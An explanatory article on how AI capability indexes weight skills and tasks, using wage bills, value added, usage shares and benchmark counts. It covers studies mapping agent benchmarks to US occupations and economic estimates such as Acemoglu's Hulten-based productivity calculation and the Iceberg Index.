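# Weighting AI capability gains by economic value or real-world usage

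## What it means to weight gains in AI capability

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by giving successive systems the same tests and comparing the scores. Each test covers some skill, and skills improve at different speeds. A new model may be far better than its predecessor at writing software but barely better at arranging a patient's care. To combine the scores into one figure for progress, researchers have to decide how much each skill counts, which is called its capability weight. Economic weighting bases these weights on wages, output or prices, so work that an economy spends more on counts for more. Usage weighting bases them on records of what people ask AI assistants to do.

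Economists have long combined unlike things in this way. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds haircuts to lorries by using relative prices as weights. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) gives a more general version of this example. The handbook covers rankings of countries, but most of the problems it describes also arise in rankings of AI models.

### The weighted sum

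In symbols, a capability index is

I = Σ wᵢsᵢ

where sᵢ is the score on skill i, wᵢ is that skill's weight, and Σ means adding up over all the skills. The weights sum to one. The "skill" may equally be a task, an occupation or a whole sector. If the weights stay fixed between two dates, the gain in the index is the weighted sum of the gains in the scores.

In a hypothetical example, a new model gains 40 points on coding, 10 on office administration and 2 on care coordination, which is the work of arranging a patient's appointments and services.

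| Skill | Gain in score | Coding-heavy weights | Office-heavy weights | Coding-and-office weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Office administration | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Care coordination | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Gain in the index** | | **30.2** | **13.6** | **24.2** |

The coding-heavy figure is 0.7 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 30.2, and the other columns use the same calculation. The model is the same in every column, but progress looks more than twice as fast in one as in another.

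Whatever the weights, the overall gain must fall between 2 and 40 points, the smallest and largest gains in the table. If every skill had risen by 15 points, every weighting would have given 15. The choice of weights therefore matters only to the extent that progress is uneven, and the evidence on that is mixed. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that scores on different subjects are highly correlated, which is why Epoch, a research group, can merge many tests into a single index. But the factor analysis in *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a method for grouping tests whose scores move together, put all four economic benchmarks with agentic, work-like tests, separate from academic knowledge and from hard reasoning. The paper's structural and predictive tests give conflicting results for those benchmarks, so the grouping is not settled.

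The choice of weights affects the size of a measured gain even when scores on different tasks are perfectly correlated. Suppose each new model scores 20 points higher than the last on coding and one point higher on care coordination. Any weights will rank the models in the same order, but the weighted average gain per model can be anywhere from one to 20 points, depending on the weights.

The weights in a sum like this are exchange rates between capabilities. A model that loses one point on coding must gain seven on care coordination to make up for it under the coding-heavy weights, but only two thirds of a point under the office-heavy weights. The OECD handbook warns that people tend to think of weights as measures of importance, when arithmetically they set how much a surplus in one area can offset a deficit in another. A geometric average allows less offsetting, so scores of 90 and 10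 have an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric average of 30.

All of this assumes that a point on one test is comparable with a point on another, which is often doubtful. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows how much the conversion to a common scale can matter. The company, which tests AI models, gives a benchmark of office projects a 15 percent weight in its Intelligence Index. Each model gets an Elo rating on that benchmark, calculated from head-to-head comparisons as in chess. The company turns the rating into a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a rise of 200 Elo points adds 1.5 points to the 100-point index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that gain without changing the 15 percent weight.

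### Why an unweighted average is a weighting

Many published scores are plain averages. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes the arithmetic mean as the default in GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, three prominent suites of language tests, despite long-standing criticism that it combines scores whose improvements may not be comparable. But equal weighting, as the OECD handbook notes, "does not mean 'no weights'". The average of three scores is a weighted sum in which each weight is one third. In the invented case, it gives a gain of 17.3 and counts a point of care coordination as equal in value to a point of coding.

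Equal weighting can also mean different things, because scores can be averaged at different levels. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, has 11 tasks in human resources and 23 in procurement and operations. It averages scores within each of six domains and then across the domains, so each domain counts for one sixth of the total. A single human-resources task therefore counts for 1/66 and a procurement task for 1/138. Averaging all the tasks in one pool would weight them equally and give procurement more than twice the influence of human resources, though either result could fairly be called an unweighted mean.

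The gap can be much wider. In version 5.0.1 of its index, Artificial Analysis gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. One test of 3,000 knowledge questions carries 15 percent of the weight, and another of 66 command-line tasks carries 10 percent. If all 5,156 questions and tasks in the index's nine tests counted equally, the knowledge questions would carry 58 percent and the command-line tasks just over 1 percent. Nobody would have chosen these implied weights, which would result from short questions being easy to write in large numbers.

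Near-duplicates have the same effect. If a second coding test is added to the three invented skills, and it is so similar to the first that the model gains 40 points on it too, the plain average rises from 17.3 to 23. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) proposes a remedy in which similar tasks share some of their weight, and notes that when benchmark designers set weights, they typically choose them arbitrarily. Applying the remedy still requires some judgement about which tasks count as similar. The OECD handbook gives the example of two indicators of business readiness, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website. Their correlation was 0.88 in 2003, but one can still argue that they measure different things and each deserve full weight.

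An index's weights also change between versions. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave its largest weight, 20 percent, to a test built on professional tasks. Version 5.0.1 of the index does not include that test. A model's score can therefore differ between versions even when the model is the same.

### Choosing tasks, weighting scores and valuing outputs

A measurement can use economic data at different points, and a benchmark that people call "economic" may use it at only one.

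A designer can use data on economic value or real-world usage in three ways. The first is choosing which tasks to test. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, selected its sectors and occupations this way. The second is weighting the scores, which means deciding how much each task or occupation adds to the total. This is a separate decision, since a designer can pick tasks by their economic importance and then give every score equal weight. The third is valuing, which assigns a sum of money to each finished piece of work so that the result is in dollars instead of points.

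Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, do all three in one study, which asks how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy. They took their tasks from GDPval, 220 of them, five for each of 44 occupations. For the weights they combined each sector's share of GDP with each occupation's share of employment inside the sector. For the values they multiplied the hours an expert had needed by the median hourly wage in the occupation:

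value of output = expert hours × median wage

A task that took an expert five hours in an occupation paying $40 an hour is worth $200. The AI gets credit for the full $200 if a judge rates its work at least as good as the expert's, and no credit otherwise.

Zeinali and colleagues deliberately kept wages out of the weights because weights based on total pay would give high-wage occupations "additional influence". For example, if two occupations of equal size pay $30 and $60 an hour, a successful four-hour task is worth $120 in the first and $240 in the second, so the better-paid occupation already contributes twice as much. If its weight were also doubled, it would contribute four times as much, because the wage would be counted twice.

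Their results show why it helps to keep the steps apart. For one model, GLM 5.2, the win-or-tie rate (the share of comparisons in which the AI's work was at least as good as the professional's) was highest in personal care and service, which includes preparing travel itineraries. The dollar value per task, after subtracting the cost of running the AI, was highest in architecture and engineering, even though the outputs and the judge were the same. The judge was a language model that agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, so small differences between categories deserve some caution. The dollar values are also estimates of what the labour would have cost, rather than amounts that customers paid.

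### Where economic and usage weights come from

The most common source of weights is the **wage bill**, the number of workers in an occupation times their average pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reports 6.4 million construction and extraction workers in the United States in May 2025, with mean pay of $65,360. Their wage bill is about $418 billion. They make up 4.1 percent of employment but about 3.8 percent of all wages, because they earn less than the national mean of $69,770. The two shares would differ much more for an occupation whose pay is far from the national mean.

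**Value added** is a sector's contribution to GDP, calculated as its sales minus its purchases from other sectors. It includes profits and other income from capital as well as wages. Suppose an oil producer and a home-care agency each pay $60 million in wages, and the producer earns another $140 million for its owners while the agency earns $10 million. They have the same weight by wage bill, but the producer's weight by value added is $200 million and the agency's is $70 million, although the producer's employees do no more paid work.

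Most researchers break occupations into tasks using O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,016 occupations in it, 2,087 detailed work activities and 18,796 tasks. Software developers have 17 tasks, including modifying existing software to fix errors. The tasks also have ratings for importance, relevance and frequency, which the latest release updated for 205 occupations, according to O*NET's *What's New?*. Researchers can use these ratings to split an occupation's wage bill among its tasks, though importance ratings don't measure hours or dollars.

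Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* applies a similar taxonomy to whole professions. The company weights capabilities by how often they appear in the real work of a field. One benchmark of workflows across business software makes up 35 percent of its strategy and operations index, 5 percent of its legal index and none of its economics index.

**Exposure** describes what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. If AI could do or speed up 6 of an occupation's 20 tasks, its exposure is 30 percent. Wan and colleagues estimate it by simulating a worker with a chatbot, listing the steps of each task, the normal time for each step and the time saved. They find that current models could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 47 percent of US occupations. They add that exposure doesn't guarantee higher productivity or job losses.

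**Usage share** is the fraction of recorded conversations or requests that concern a given task. If 300 of 1,000 conversations are about fixing code, that task has a usage share of 30 percent. Exposure and usage can differ widely. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, is little used for 79 percent of the tasks on which Wan and colleagues predict substantial savings. Anthropic's figures for January 2026 cover only 17.2 percent of O*NET tasks, because the company publishes data on a task only above a minimum number of conversations or accounts. Using those figures directly as weights would give all other O*NET tasks a weight of zero.

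### Measuring gains in compute

Some researchers express progress in training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, instead of test points. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) wanted to compare techniques that help on different tests, but saw no way to compare 10 percent more accuracy in mathematics with 10 percent more on a quiz. They instead used the **compute-equivalent gain**. To calculate it, researchers train a model with compute C, add the new technique and record the improved score. They then estimate C′, the compute that would reach the same score without the technique. The gain is C′/C. If a model without the technique would need five times the compute to reach that score, the gain is 5.

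That puts different tests in a common unit, but the tests still need weights. For InstructGPT, an early method of training models to follow instructions, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction following, more than 130 on some other language tests, and none on many others. A single figure for the technique would depend on how much each test counts.

**Effective compute** applies the same idea to a whole training run. Davidson (2023) defines it in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* as physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software, meaning the ideas and algorithms behind the training. One operation with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses an "algorithmic multiplier" to adjust for software quality.

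### How the idea entered AI forecasting

OpenAI's charter, reported on April 10, 2018, in The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), is an early use of economic weights to define advanced AI. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" but does not specify how to count "most". On one reading, the work at which AI beats people must have weights that add up to more than half. Suppose that in the invented case AI outperforms people only at coding. It then passes with the coding-heavy weights, at 0.7, but fails with the office-heavy weights, at 0.2, and with the coding-and-office weights, at exactly 0.5. OpenAI's newer statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), keeps the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity but does not repeat the economic definition.

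One can also define general intelligence without weights. The OECD, which expects AI capabilities to advance at different speeds in different domains, scores them on nine separate five-level scales. It suggests that reaching the top level on all nine could mark human-level general intelligence, so that no amount of skill in one domain would make up for a failure in another.

Davidson forecast how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Cognitive" here covers any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain performs, including a plumber's interpretation of what is in front of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find the necessary engineering and workflow changes profitable, and could complete them within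 a year if they made it a priority. A task also counts as automated only if there is enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does it. The median result of the simulations was about three years.

Davidson says the 20 percent starting point is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as automated driving might reach 5 percent, and the effects could already be transformative by 50 percent. World GDP was about $100 trillion, and workers received about half of it, so a fifth of the work is worth roughly $10 trillion a year. This estimate measures economic value by pay. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical companion to the forecast, instead uses each task's share of output, and the two measures can differ for tasks that use a lot of capital.

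Fixing the weights at 2020 keeps automation from shrinking the measured importance of the tasks it takes over. Once machines do a task cheaply, its share of GDP tends to fall and spending moves towards work that people still do, a pattern economists call the Baumol effect. Weights that followed current spending would therefore fall for automated tasks. The OECD handbook also accepts constant weights for following change over time, but recommends changing them when the aim is to set priorities. An index based on 2020 gives no weight to kinds of work that appear later. Davidson concedes that the economy has no fixed set of tasks and that AI will itself help to create new ones.

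## The weights that research benchmarks imply

Davidson chose fixed economic weights, but most people who follow AI progress choose none and simply read the benchmark results that researchers publish, many of which concern software. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) measured how far these benchmarks depart from the work people do. They collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps by acting in a browser, a desktop or some other environment. They mapped the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks onto the 1,016 US occupations in O*NET and compared the result with how many people do each kind of work and what they earn.

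### From test items to occupations

The mapping uses two classifications, both derived from O*NET. One divides 23 job families, such as management or legal work, into occupations and then into individual tasks. The other groups activities that many jobs share, such as getting information or coordinating with colleagues, into 41 skills. OpenAI's GPT-5 read each benchmark task together with the classification and listed every branch that applied. In an example from *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the programming exercise "implement bubble sort" maps to the O*NET task of writing and maintaining computer programs and to the skill of working with computers.

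Labelling every task would have been expensive, so Wang and colleagues worked with a sample of 10,288. They drew tasks from each large benchmark in batches of five until further batches added almost no new branches, which took about 300 tasks for most of these benchmarks. The sample includes 300 of WorkArena's 16,833 tasks, 300 of WebShop's 12,251, and 860 of ColBench's 20,020. Those three benchmarks make up 68 percent of the full collection but 14 percent of the sample.

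This procedure preserves the range of work in each benchmark but not the amount of each kind. Wang and colleagues reshuffled the sampled tasks 500 times and found that the range stayed stable. This suggests that the sample covers the range well, but it doesn't show that the sample's proportions match those of the 72,342 tasks.

GPT-5 assigned 91.2 percent of the examples to job families and 95.5 percent to skills. When people checked some of its choices, they agreed with it about nine times in ten, but the paper gives two accounts of this check. The main text describes two annotators and 90 examples, with agreement of 90.9 percent on job families and 89.3 percent on skills. An appendix describes three graduate students and 20 examples from each benchmark, with agreement of 92 and 93 percent.

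Some of the remaining cases fall on the boundary that matters most, between computing and other kinds of work. "Build a music recommendation system" could count as media work because of its content, or as computing because somebody has to program it. Mistakes in such cases would move examples into or out of the computing family, but an error rate of about 10 percent is far too small to produce the imbalance that Wang and colleagues found.

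### Benchmark counts against jobs and pay

For each job family d, Wang and colleagues calculate three quantities:

effort(d) = number of benchmark examples mapped to d

employment(d) = Σ employment(o)

capital(d) = Σ salary(o) × employment(o)

The sums run over the occupations o in the family. "Capital" is a confusing name, since the formula leaves out profits and every other return to capital. It gives a wage bill, but uses each occupation's median salary instead of the mean, which makes it less sensitive to very high earners. DeepLearning.AI's article gives totals of $1,326.3 billion for management and $563.6 billion for computing. Mean pay and headcounts for May 2024, tabulated from official data in *salary by occupation group*, give about $1,555 billion and $607 billion. Using medians therefore lowers the total by 15 percent for management but only 7 percent for computing.

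The computer and mathematical family has by far the most examples. The DeepLearning.AI article lists 8,622 there, compared with 3,186 in office and administrative support and 676 in management. Wang and colleagues report percentages of 19,179 examples, nearly twice as many as they sampled, probably because they count an example once in every family it belongs to, and 77.1 percent belong to more than one. If so, computing accounts for about 45 percent of all family labels, and up to 84 percent of the sampled tasks have a computing label, often alongside another.

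Wang and colleagues contrast this with computing's share of employment, which they give as 7.6 percent. Their project page, *AI Agents for Human Work*, puts the other 92.4 percent of employment outside computing. The official share for computer and mathematical occupations is 3.4 percent, less than half of the 7.6 percent they give, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026). A change between years can't explain the gap, because these occupations had 5.2 million workers in May 2024 and 5.3 million a year later. The lower share strengthens their argument, since it makes the mismatch between tests and jobs wider than they said.

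The table compares the benchmark shares with official employment shares and wage bills. Except where marked, each wage bill is the number of workers multiplied by their mean pay in the Bureau of Labor Statistics data for May 2025.

| Job family | Share of benchmark examples | Share of employment | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | about 45% | 3.4% | $632 billion |
| Office and administrative support | about 17% | 11.4% | $870 billion (2024, median pay) |
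| Management | 1.4% | 7.2% | $1,617 billion |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 1.7% | $280 billion |
| Legal | 0.3% | 0.8% | $175 billion (2024) |

The 1.4 percent figure for management comes from the paper. The DeepLearning.AI article's count of 676 would make it 3.5 percent. The article also names a different model for the mapping, so the two may use different versions of the data. By either figure, management has far fewer examples than its employment or pay would suggest.

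Healthcare practitioners earn about $1.07 trillion in total, business and financial staff $1.0 trillion, teachers and librarians $615 billion, and scientists $139 billion. All US wages in the survey come to about $10.8 trillion, of which computing accounts for 5.8 percent and management 14.9 percent. Computing's weight in the benchmark counts is roughly 13 times its share of workers and about eight times its share of wages.

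Physical work explains some of the imbalance, because software agents can't do it. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues had a language model label each O*NET task as digital or physical. It labelled 88 percent of management work, 70 percent of legal work, and 71 percent of architecture and engineering work as digital. These job families account for only 1.4, 0.3 and 0.7 percent of the benchmark examples, respectively, so a lack of digital work can't explain why they are tested so little.

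I would read the 88 percent loosely, though.

The prompt allowed only two answers, but much of a manager's work, such as settling a dispute between colleagues, is neither manual labour nor something an agent can do in a browser.

The pattern for skills is similar. Wang and colleagues multiply each occupation's headcount by O*NET's rating of how important the skill is in that job, so the result measures the skill's relative importance across the labour market, not the number of workers who use it. Benchmark examples cluster on getting information and working with computers, while very few involve interacting with other people. Neither of the two favoured skills has an unusually small share of employment. Wang and colleagues stress that the shares are only 3.1 and 2.4 percent, but the total is split among 41 skills, so the average is 2.4 percent. The neglect of interaction with other people,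 which is part of most jobs, is better evidence of imbalance.

### Why the tests cluster in software

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to "methodological convenience". Researchers favour tasks they can state in a few sentences and check automatically. A programmer's fix either passes the tests or fails them, whereas a manager's reorganisation plan has vaguer aims and may take months to show results.

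This account is plausible, but the mapping doesn't test it. The counts would look much the same if researchers wrote benchmarks about the work they knew best, or if AI companies cared most about coding. Separating these explanations would require comparing kinds of work that researchers know equally well but that differ in how easily a computer can check them.

One reply to the whole complaint is that software is a tool for many other kinds of work, so an agent that gets better at programming may also get better at accounting or logistics. Wang and colleagues concede part of this but argue that general programming tests miss what is particular to each field. For example, an agent may write a flawless script for a contract database and still not know which clause a client should worry about. The correlations between benchmark scores that Epoch AI reports give the reply limited support.

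An earlier study, *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021, Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research), built this carry-over into its method. It linked 328 AI benchmarks to 59 kinds of work task through 14 cognitive abilities, such as planning or understanding language. This gives a Go benchmark credit for the memory, learning and planning needed to play well, which are useful in some paid work. Matching benchmarks directly to jobs would give it no economic relevance, because nobody's job requires an AI that plays Go.

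Even so, Tolan and colleagues found that some of the most intensely researched abilities were linked mainly to tasks with comparatively little labour input in advanced economies. Their examples were visual processing, auditory processing and sensorimotor interaction (coordinating perception with movement). Today's software agents did not yet exist, so the imbalance differed from the current one. The comparison suggests that AI research had drifted away from the distribution of paid work well before coding benchmarks became dominant, and that the mismatch remains even after allowing for transferable abilities.

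### Mercor's map of covered work

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, examines which occupations are covered by existing benchmarks. It uses 29 benchmarks and a labelling method that follows Wang and colleagues. A language model tags each test prompt with every O*NET task it resembles. A task counts as covered if it has at least five prompts, and an occupation counts as covered if it has at least one covered task.

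By that threshold, the benchmarks cover 208 of 923 occupations, or 23 percent. They cover only 924 of 18,797 tasks, or 5 percent. The occupational figure is generous because an occupation with 20 tasks counts as covered if the benchmarks cover one of them. Six of the 22 job families have no covered occupations.

Computing leads again, with 29 of its 36 occupations covered. Management has 21 of 56, architecture and engineering 19 of 56, and healthcare practitioners 12 of 89. Legal work has 5 of 7, which is surprisingly high given that it had only 0.3 percent of the examples in the earlier study. The two studies use different lists of benchmarks, and this one counts occupations covered rather than examples. A few dozen prompts can be enough to cover an occupation even if they are a tiny share of all prompts.

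Mercor also estimates that Americans spend 90 percent of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. It combines the map with language-model estimates of how workers divide their time. The 90 percent includes physical and face-to-face work, so the share of hours spent on untested computer work is much smaller.

Mercor found that benchmarks are more likely to cover a task when the total pay of its occupation is higher, which fits poorly with the convenience explanation. Mercor takes this as a sign that researchers are starting with the largest labour markets. Its benchmarks heavily cover the lawyers' tasks that AI could affect, but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work is similarly exposed to AI. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, had concluded that economic value did little to guide benchmark design.

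Mercor's selection may explain part of the difference. The company preferred benchmarks of economically valuable work, and it capped the number from each job family because software and research tests are so common. Such a list would tend to follow pay more closely than the field as a whole does. Both findings could also be true, since researchers may favor software because it is convenient and choose lawyers over court clerks because lawyers are paid more.

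Mercor has a commercial interest in finding low benchmark coverage, because it supplies AI laboratories and other firms with evaluations and training built on a network of human experts (Foody, 2026). It acknowledges that its incomplete list of benchmarks lowers its coverage estimates, and that the cap understates coverage in software. It also left out benchmarks that leading models have largely solved, so some work may look untested because AI already does well on the available tests. The exact percentages are provisional, but it is harder to attribute the low coverage of healthcare and education to these choices alone.

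### When a count becomes a weight

These counts show where researchers have focused. They become capability weights only when someone pools the scores so that each test item contributes equally to the total.

Suppose a new model gains 20 points on computing tasks and 5 points on everything else. If computing makes up 45 percent of a pooled test, the overall gain is 0.45 × 20 + 0.55 × 5 = 11.75 points. If computing is weighted by its 3.4 percent share of employment instead, the gain is 5.5 points, and if it is weighted by its 5.8 percent share of wages, the gain is 5.9 points. In this example, the test's implied weights roughly double the measured gain, while switching from employment to wage weights changes it by only about 0.4 points.

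But few people pool scores in that way. Developers usually report each benchmark separately, and the makers of composite indexes often set weights by category. Artificial Analysis gives coding a quarter of the weight in its index, which is still far above computing's share of jobs or wages. But Artificial Analysis chose that weight, and the counts by Wang and colleagues are not evidence about it.

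Even among the 43 benchmarks, the implied weights depend on how the tasks are pooled. ColBench would make up 28 percent of the total if every original task counted equally, 8 percent in the reduced sample, and 2 percent if every benchmark counted equally. The tasks also differ greatly in size, so counting them equally would give a bubble sort the same weight as a whole freelance project. Of the tasks that Wang and colleagues mapped, 27 percent need only one skill and 33 percent need four or more.

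The amount of research attention a task gets is also a poor guide to how well AI can do it. Tolan and colleagues warn that research intensity is not necessarily a good proxy for future progress, because breakthroughs don't always come where the effort goes. In the agent records that Wang and colleagues collected, success in software engineering fell sharply as tasks grew more complex, even though software has many benchmarks, and agents could handle more complexity in design. This comparison is rough because the records mix different agents and benchmarks. *Benchmarking the Future of Work* (Gulati, 2025) links progress on benchmarks to the tasks in each occupation instead of counting benchmarks, which is closer to what is needed to measure capability gains.

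The number of benchmarks in a field could also affect how fast AI improves there. Wang and colleagues describe benchmarks as a primary driver of agent development, because developers train on similar tasks and judge their systems by the results. If that is right, a surplus of coding tests makes AI improve faster at coding, and the imbalance affects the scores even before anyone weights them. Their study maps the tests that existed at one point in time, so it cannot show how strong this effect is. Researchers could estimate it by following job families that gain new benchmarks and checking whether agents then improve faster on work that is in the same families but not covered by the new tests.

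## Weighting by the wage bills of exposed occupations

Benchmark counts give computing about eight times the weight that its share of US wages would. One remedy is to estimate how much AI can do in each occupation, then weight each occupation by its wage bill. Labour economists developed this kind of calculation to study earlier machines, and several teams have applied it to AI, with very different results. Using nearly the same formula, one economist put the productivity gain at under 1 percent over ten years, while an AI company's estimate works out at about 11 percent.

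### From a task score to a national total

The calculation has three steps. Researchers score AI on each task, average the scores within each occupation, and then average across occupations, with wage bills as the weights. In symbols:

national score = Σₒ (Wₒ / W) × Σₜ πₒₜaₒₜ

Here aₒₜ is AI's score on task t in occupation o, and πₒₜ is the task's weight within that occupation, where the weights sum to one. Wₒ is the occupation's wage bill, and W is the total wage bill of all occupations.

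A hypothetical economy has one million account clerks earning $60,000 each and four million care aides earning $35,000 each. Their wage bills are $60 billion and $140 billion, so the capability weights are 0.3 and 0.7. If AI scores 46 percent on the clerks' work and 10 percent on the aides', the national score is 0.3 × 46 + 0.7 × 10 = 20.8 percent. Weighting by headcount would give 17.2 percent, because the aides outnumber the clerks four to one.

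US data show a gap in the same direction. In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) looked at tasks that would take at most half the time with a language model built into software. These tasks make up 51 percent of the wage bill in their sample but 42 percent of full-time-equivalent employment. The tasks that language models can't speed up this much are mostly manual and pay less, so they account for 43 percent of employment but only 34 percent of wages.

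The labels in that comparison are yes-or-no judgements of whether AI could halve the time a task takes, but scores can also be based on human abilities. Gulati links benchmark results to 52 abilities and then to occupations. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, also use abilities, scoring AI at 0.95 for written comprehension and 0.10 for manual dexterity. A yes-or-no label is a limited measure of progress because it changes only once, when AI crosses the threshold, and misses every improvement before and after.

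### Choosing weights for the tasks within a job

O*NET lists the tasks in each occupation but doesn't record how long they take, so researchers have to weight tasks by something other than recorded time. Gupta and Kumar multiply each task's importance rating by its relevance rating, then divide by the sum of these products for the occupation. Others use how often each task is done, or ask a language model to estimate the hours. The example of the invented clerks shows how much the choice of weights can affect the result.

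| Clerk's task | AI score | Importance (1–5) | Times a year | Hours each time | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices | 90% | 3 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 600 |
| Preparing accounts | 50% | 4 | 50 | 12 | 600 |
| Settling supplier disputes | 10% | 5 | 200 | 4 | 800 |

Weighting tasks by importance gives AI a score of 43 percent on the whole job, while weighting by hours gives 46 percent and weighting by frequency gives 76 percent. The frequency-weighted score is so high because the clerks enter invoices often but quickly.

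Bouquet and Sheffi weight each task by how often workers do it. O*NET asks workers whether a task is part of their job and, if so, how often they do it, on a seven-point scale. Bouquet and Sheffi convert the answers into times per year, so "daily" becomes 260 and "hourly or more" becomes 2,080. They average these over all the workers surveyed, counting zero for those who never do the task, and divide each task's average by the sum for all tasks in the occupation. For farm labour contractors, supervising employees averages about 471 times a year out of 1,960 for all seven tasks, so its weight is 24 percent. Driving and directing workers to their sites gets 6 percent. Equal weights would give each task 14 percent.

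These shares sum to one, so they also divide up an occupation's wage bill. For example, supervision accounts for 24 percent of contractors' pay. On average across occupations, the top three tasks make up about 31 percent of the work, so a good score on a few tasks can carry a lot of weight.

The weak point of weighting tasks by frequency is the assumption that every task takes equally long each time. Bouquet and Sheffi tested this by assuming that non-routine tasks take twice as long as routine ones, and their original shares still explained 86 percent of the variation in the new ones. That fell to 56 percent when they made non-routine tasks five times as long. They think durations are unlikely to differ by more than ten to one, which seems optimistic. A one-minute check every working hour adds up to about 35 hours a year, while one annual audit might take three weeks, or 120 hours, yet weighting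 by frequency would give the check 2,080 times the weight of the audit.

They also used each weighting to measure how specialised jobs are, then checked whether specialised jobs pay more. With frequency shares, a one-standard-deviation increase in specialisation goes with about 6 percent higher pay. With importance ratings, it goes with about 4 percent lower pay. The two weightings clearly aren't interchangeable, but this result favours frequency only if we assume that specialised work ought to pay more.

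The choice of task weights can make a lightly covered occupation look heavily covered, or the reverse. Anthropic (2026), a January report on how people use Claude, found only two of data entry workers' nine tasks in its usage records. But one of these, reading and entering data from documents, is their largest task, and Claude usually succeeds at it. After weighting for time, frequency and success, data entry became one of the occupations that AI covers most. Coverage of microbiologists fell, because Claude covers half their tasks but not the laboratory work that takes up most of their time. The exact figures may give too much weight to frequent tasks, because the time estimates were already in hours per week and adjusting them for frequency risks counting it twice.

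### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's calculation

A national exposure score measures how much work AI could affect, which is different from how much the economy would gain. To get from one to the other, economists use a result by the economist Charles Hulten. In plain terms, when a small improvement makes some activity cheaper, the gain to the whole economy is

gain = the activity's share of total costs × the proportion of its cost saved

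If an economy spends $5 of every $100 on bookkeeping and software cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 10 percent, the economy saves 50 cents, or 0.5 percent of its spending. Nobody has to trace where the 50 cents goes, because it will buy about 50 cents' worth of something else. In a competitive market, people already spend each dollar where they get the most for it, so the last dollar is worth about the same in every use.

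This gives cost shares a justification that counts of test items lack. Under the theorem's conditions, the weighted sum equals the gain in output, but only if the scores being weighted are cost savings. An improvement from 60 to 80 percent on an accounting test doesn't cut the cost of accounting by 20 percent, and may not cut it at all if someone still has to check every entry.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI. About 20 percent of US work, weighted by pay, was exposed to AI by an earlier estimate. Another estimate, from research on computer vision, suggested that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23 percent of exposed work within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 percent. For the saving, Acemoglu took an average cut of 27 percent in labour costs from experiments with AI tools. Labour makes up a little over half of the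 cost of the work, so the total saving is about 15 percent:

0.046 × 0.154 = 0.0071, or about 0.7 percent

The result is a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, pointed out when the draft appeared that the gain covers the whole ten years. The annual gain is therefore only about 0.07 percent. A later revision lowered the ten-year total to 0.66 percent. Acemoglu also argued that the experiments covered tasks that were easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks brought the draft's figure below 0.55 percent.

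These inputs describe AI as of early 2024, and today's systems can do much more, but the formula still works with new numbers. If firms automated all of the exposed 20 percent and halved its cost, the gain would be 10 percent.

### The Iceberg Index

Some researchers calculate only the exposed share and express it in dollars. Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) did this for the US labour market in *The Iceberg Index*, a project led from MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They modelled 151 million workers in 923 occupations and 3,000 counties, with more than 32,000 skills. They also catalogued over 13,000 AI tools, such as coding assistants and workflow software. A language model inferred each tool's skills from its description, and people then reviewed the results.

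Chopra and colleagues count a skill as automatable if a language model can perform it using an existing tool. For each occupation, they combine the importance, automatability and prevalence of its skills into a score from 0 to 100 percent, then convert it into dollars using employment and wages. AI's technical reach across administrative, financial and professional work comes to 11.7 percent of US wage value, or about $1.2 trillion. The figure for technology jobs, where AI use is most visible, is 2.2 percent, or $211 billion. In Tennessee, the technology figure is only 1.3 percent, but the broader one is 11.6 percent because the state's factories and supply chains employ many office workers.

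The dollar figures are rough. Chopra and colleagues put the labour market at over $9.4 trillion, and 11.7 percent of that is $1.1 trillion. They also spread the $211 billion over 1.9 million technology workers, or about $111,000 each, which is close to a full salary. The $211 billion may therefore include the whole wage for each job instead of only the part for work AI can do, in which case it isn't comparable with the 11.7 percent.

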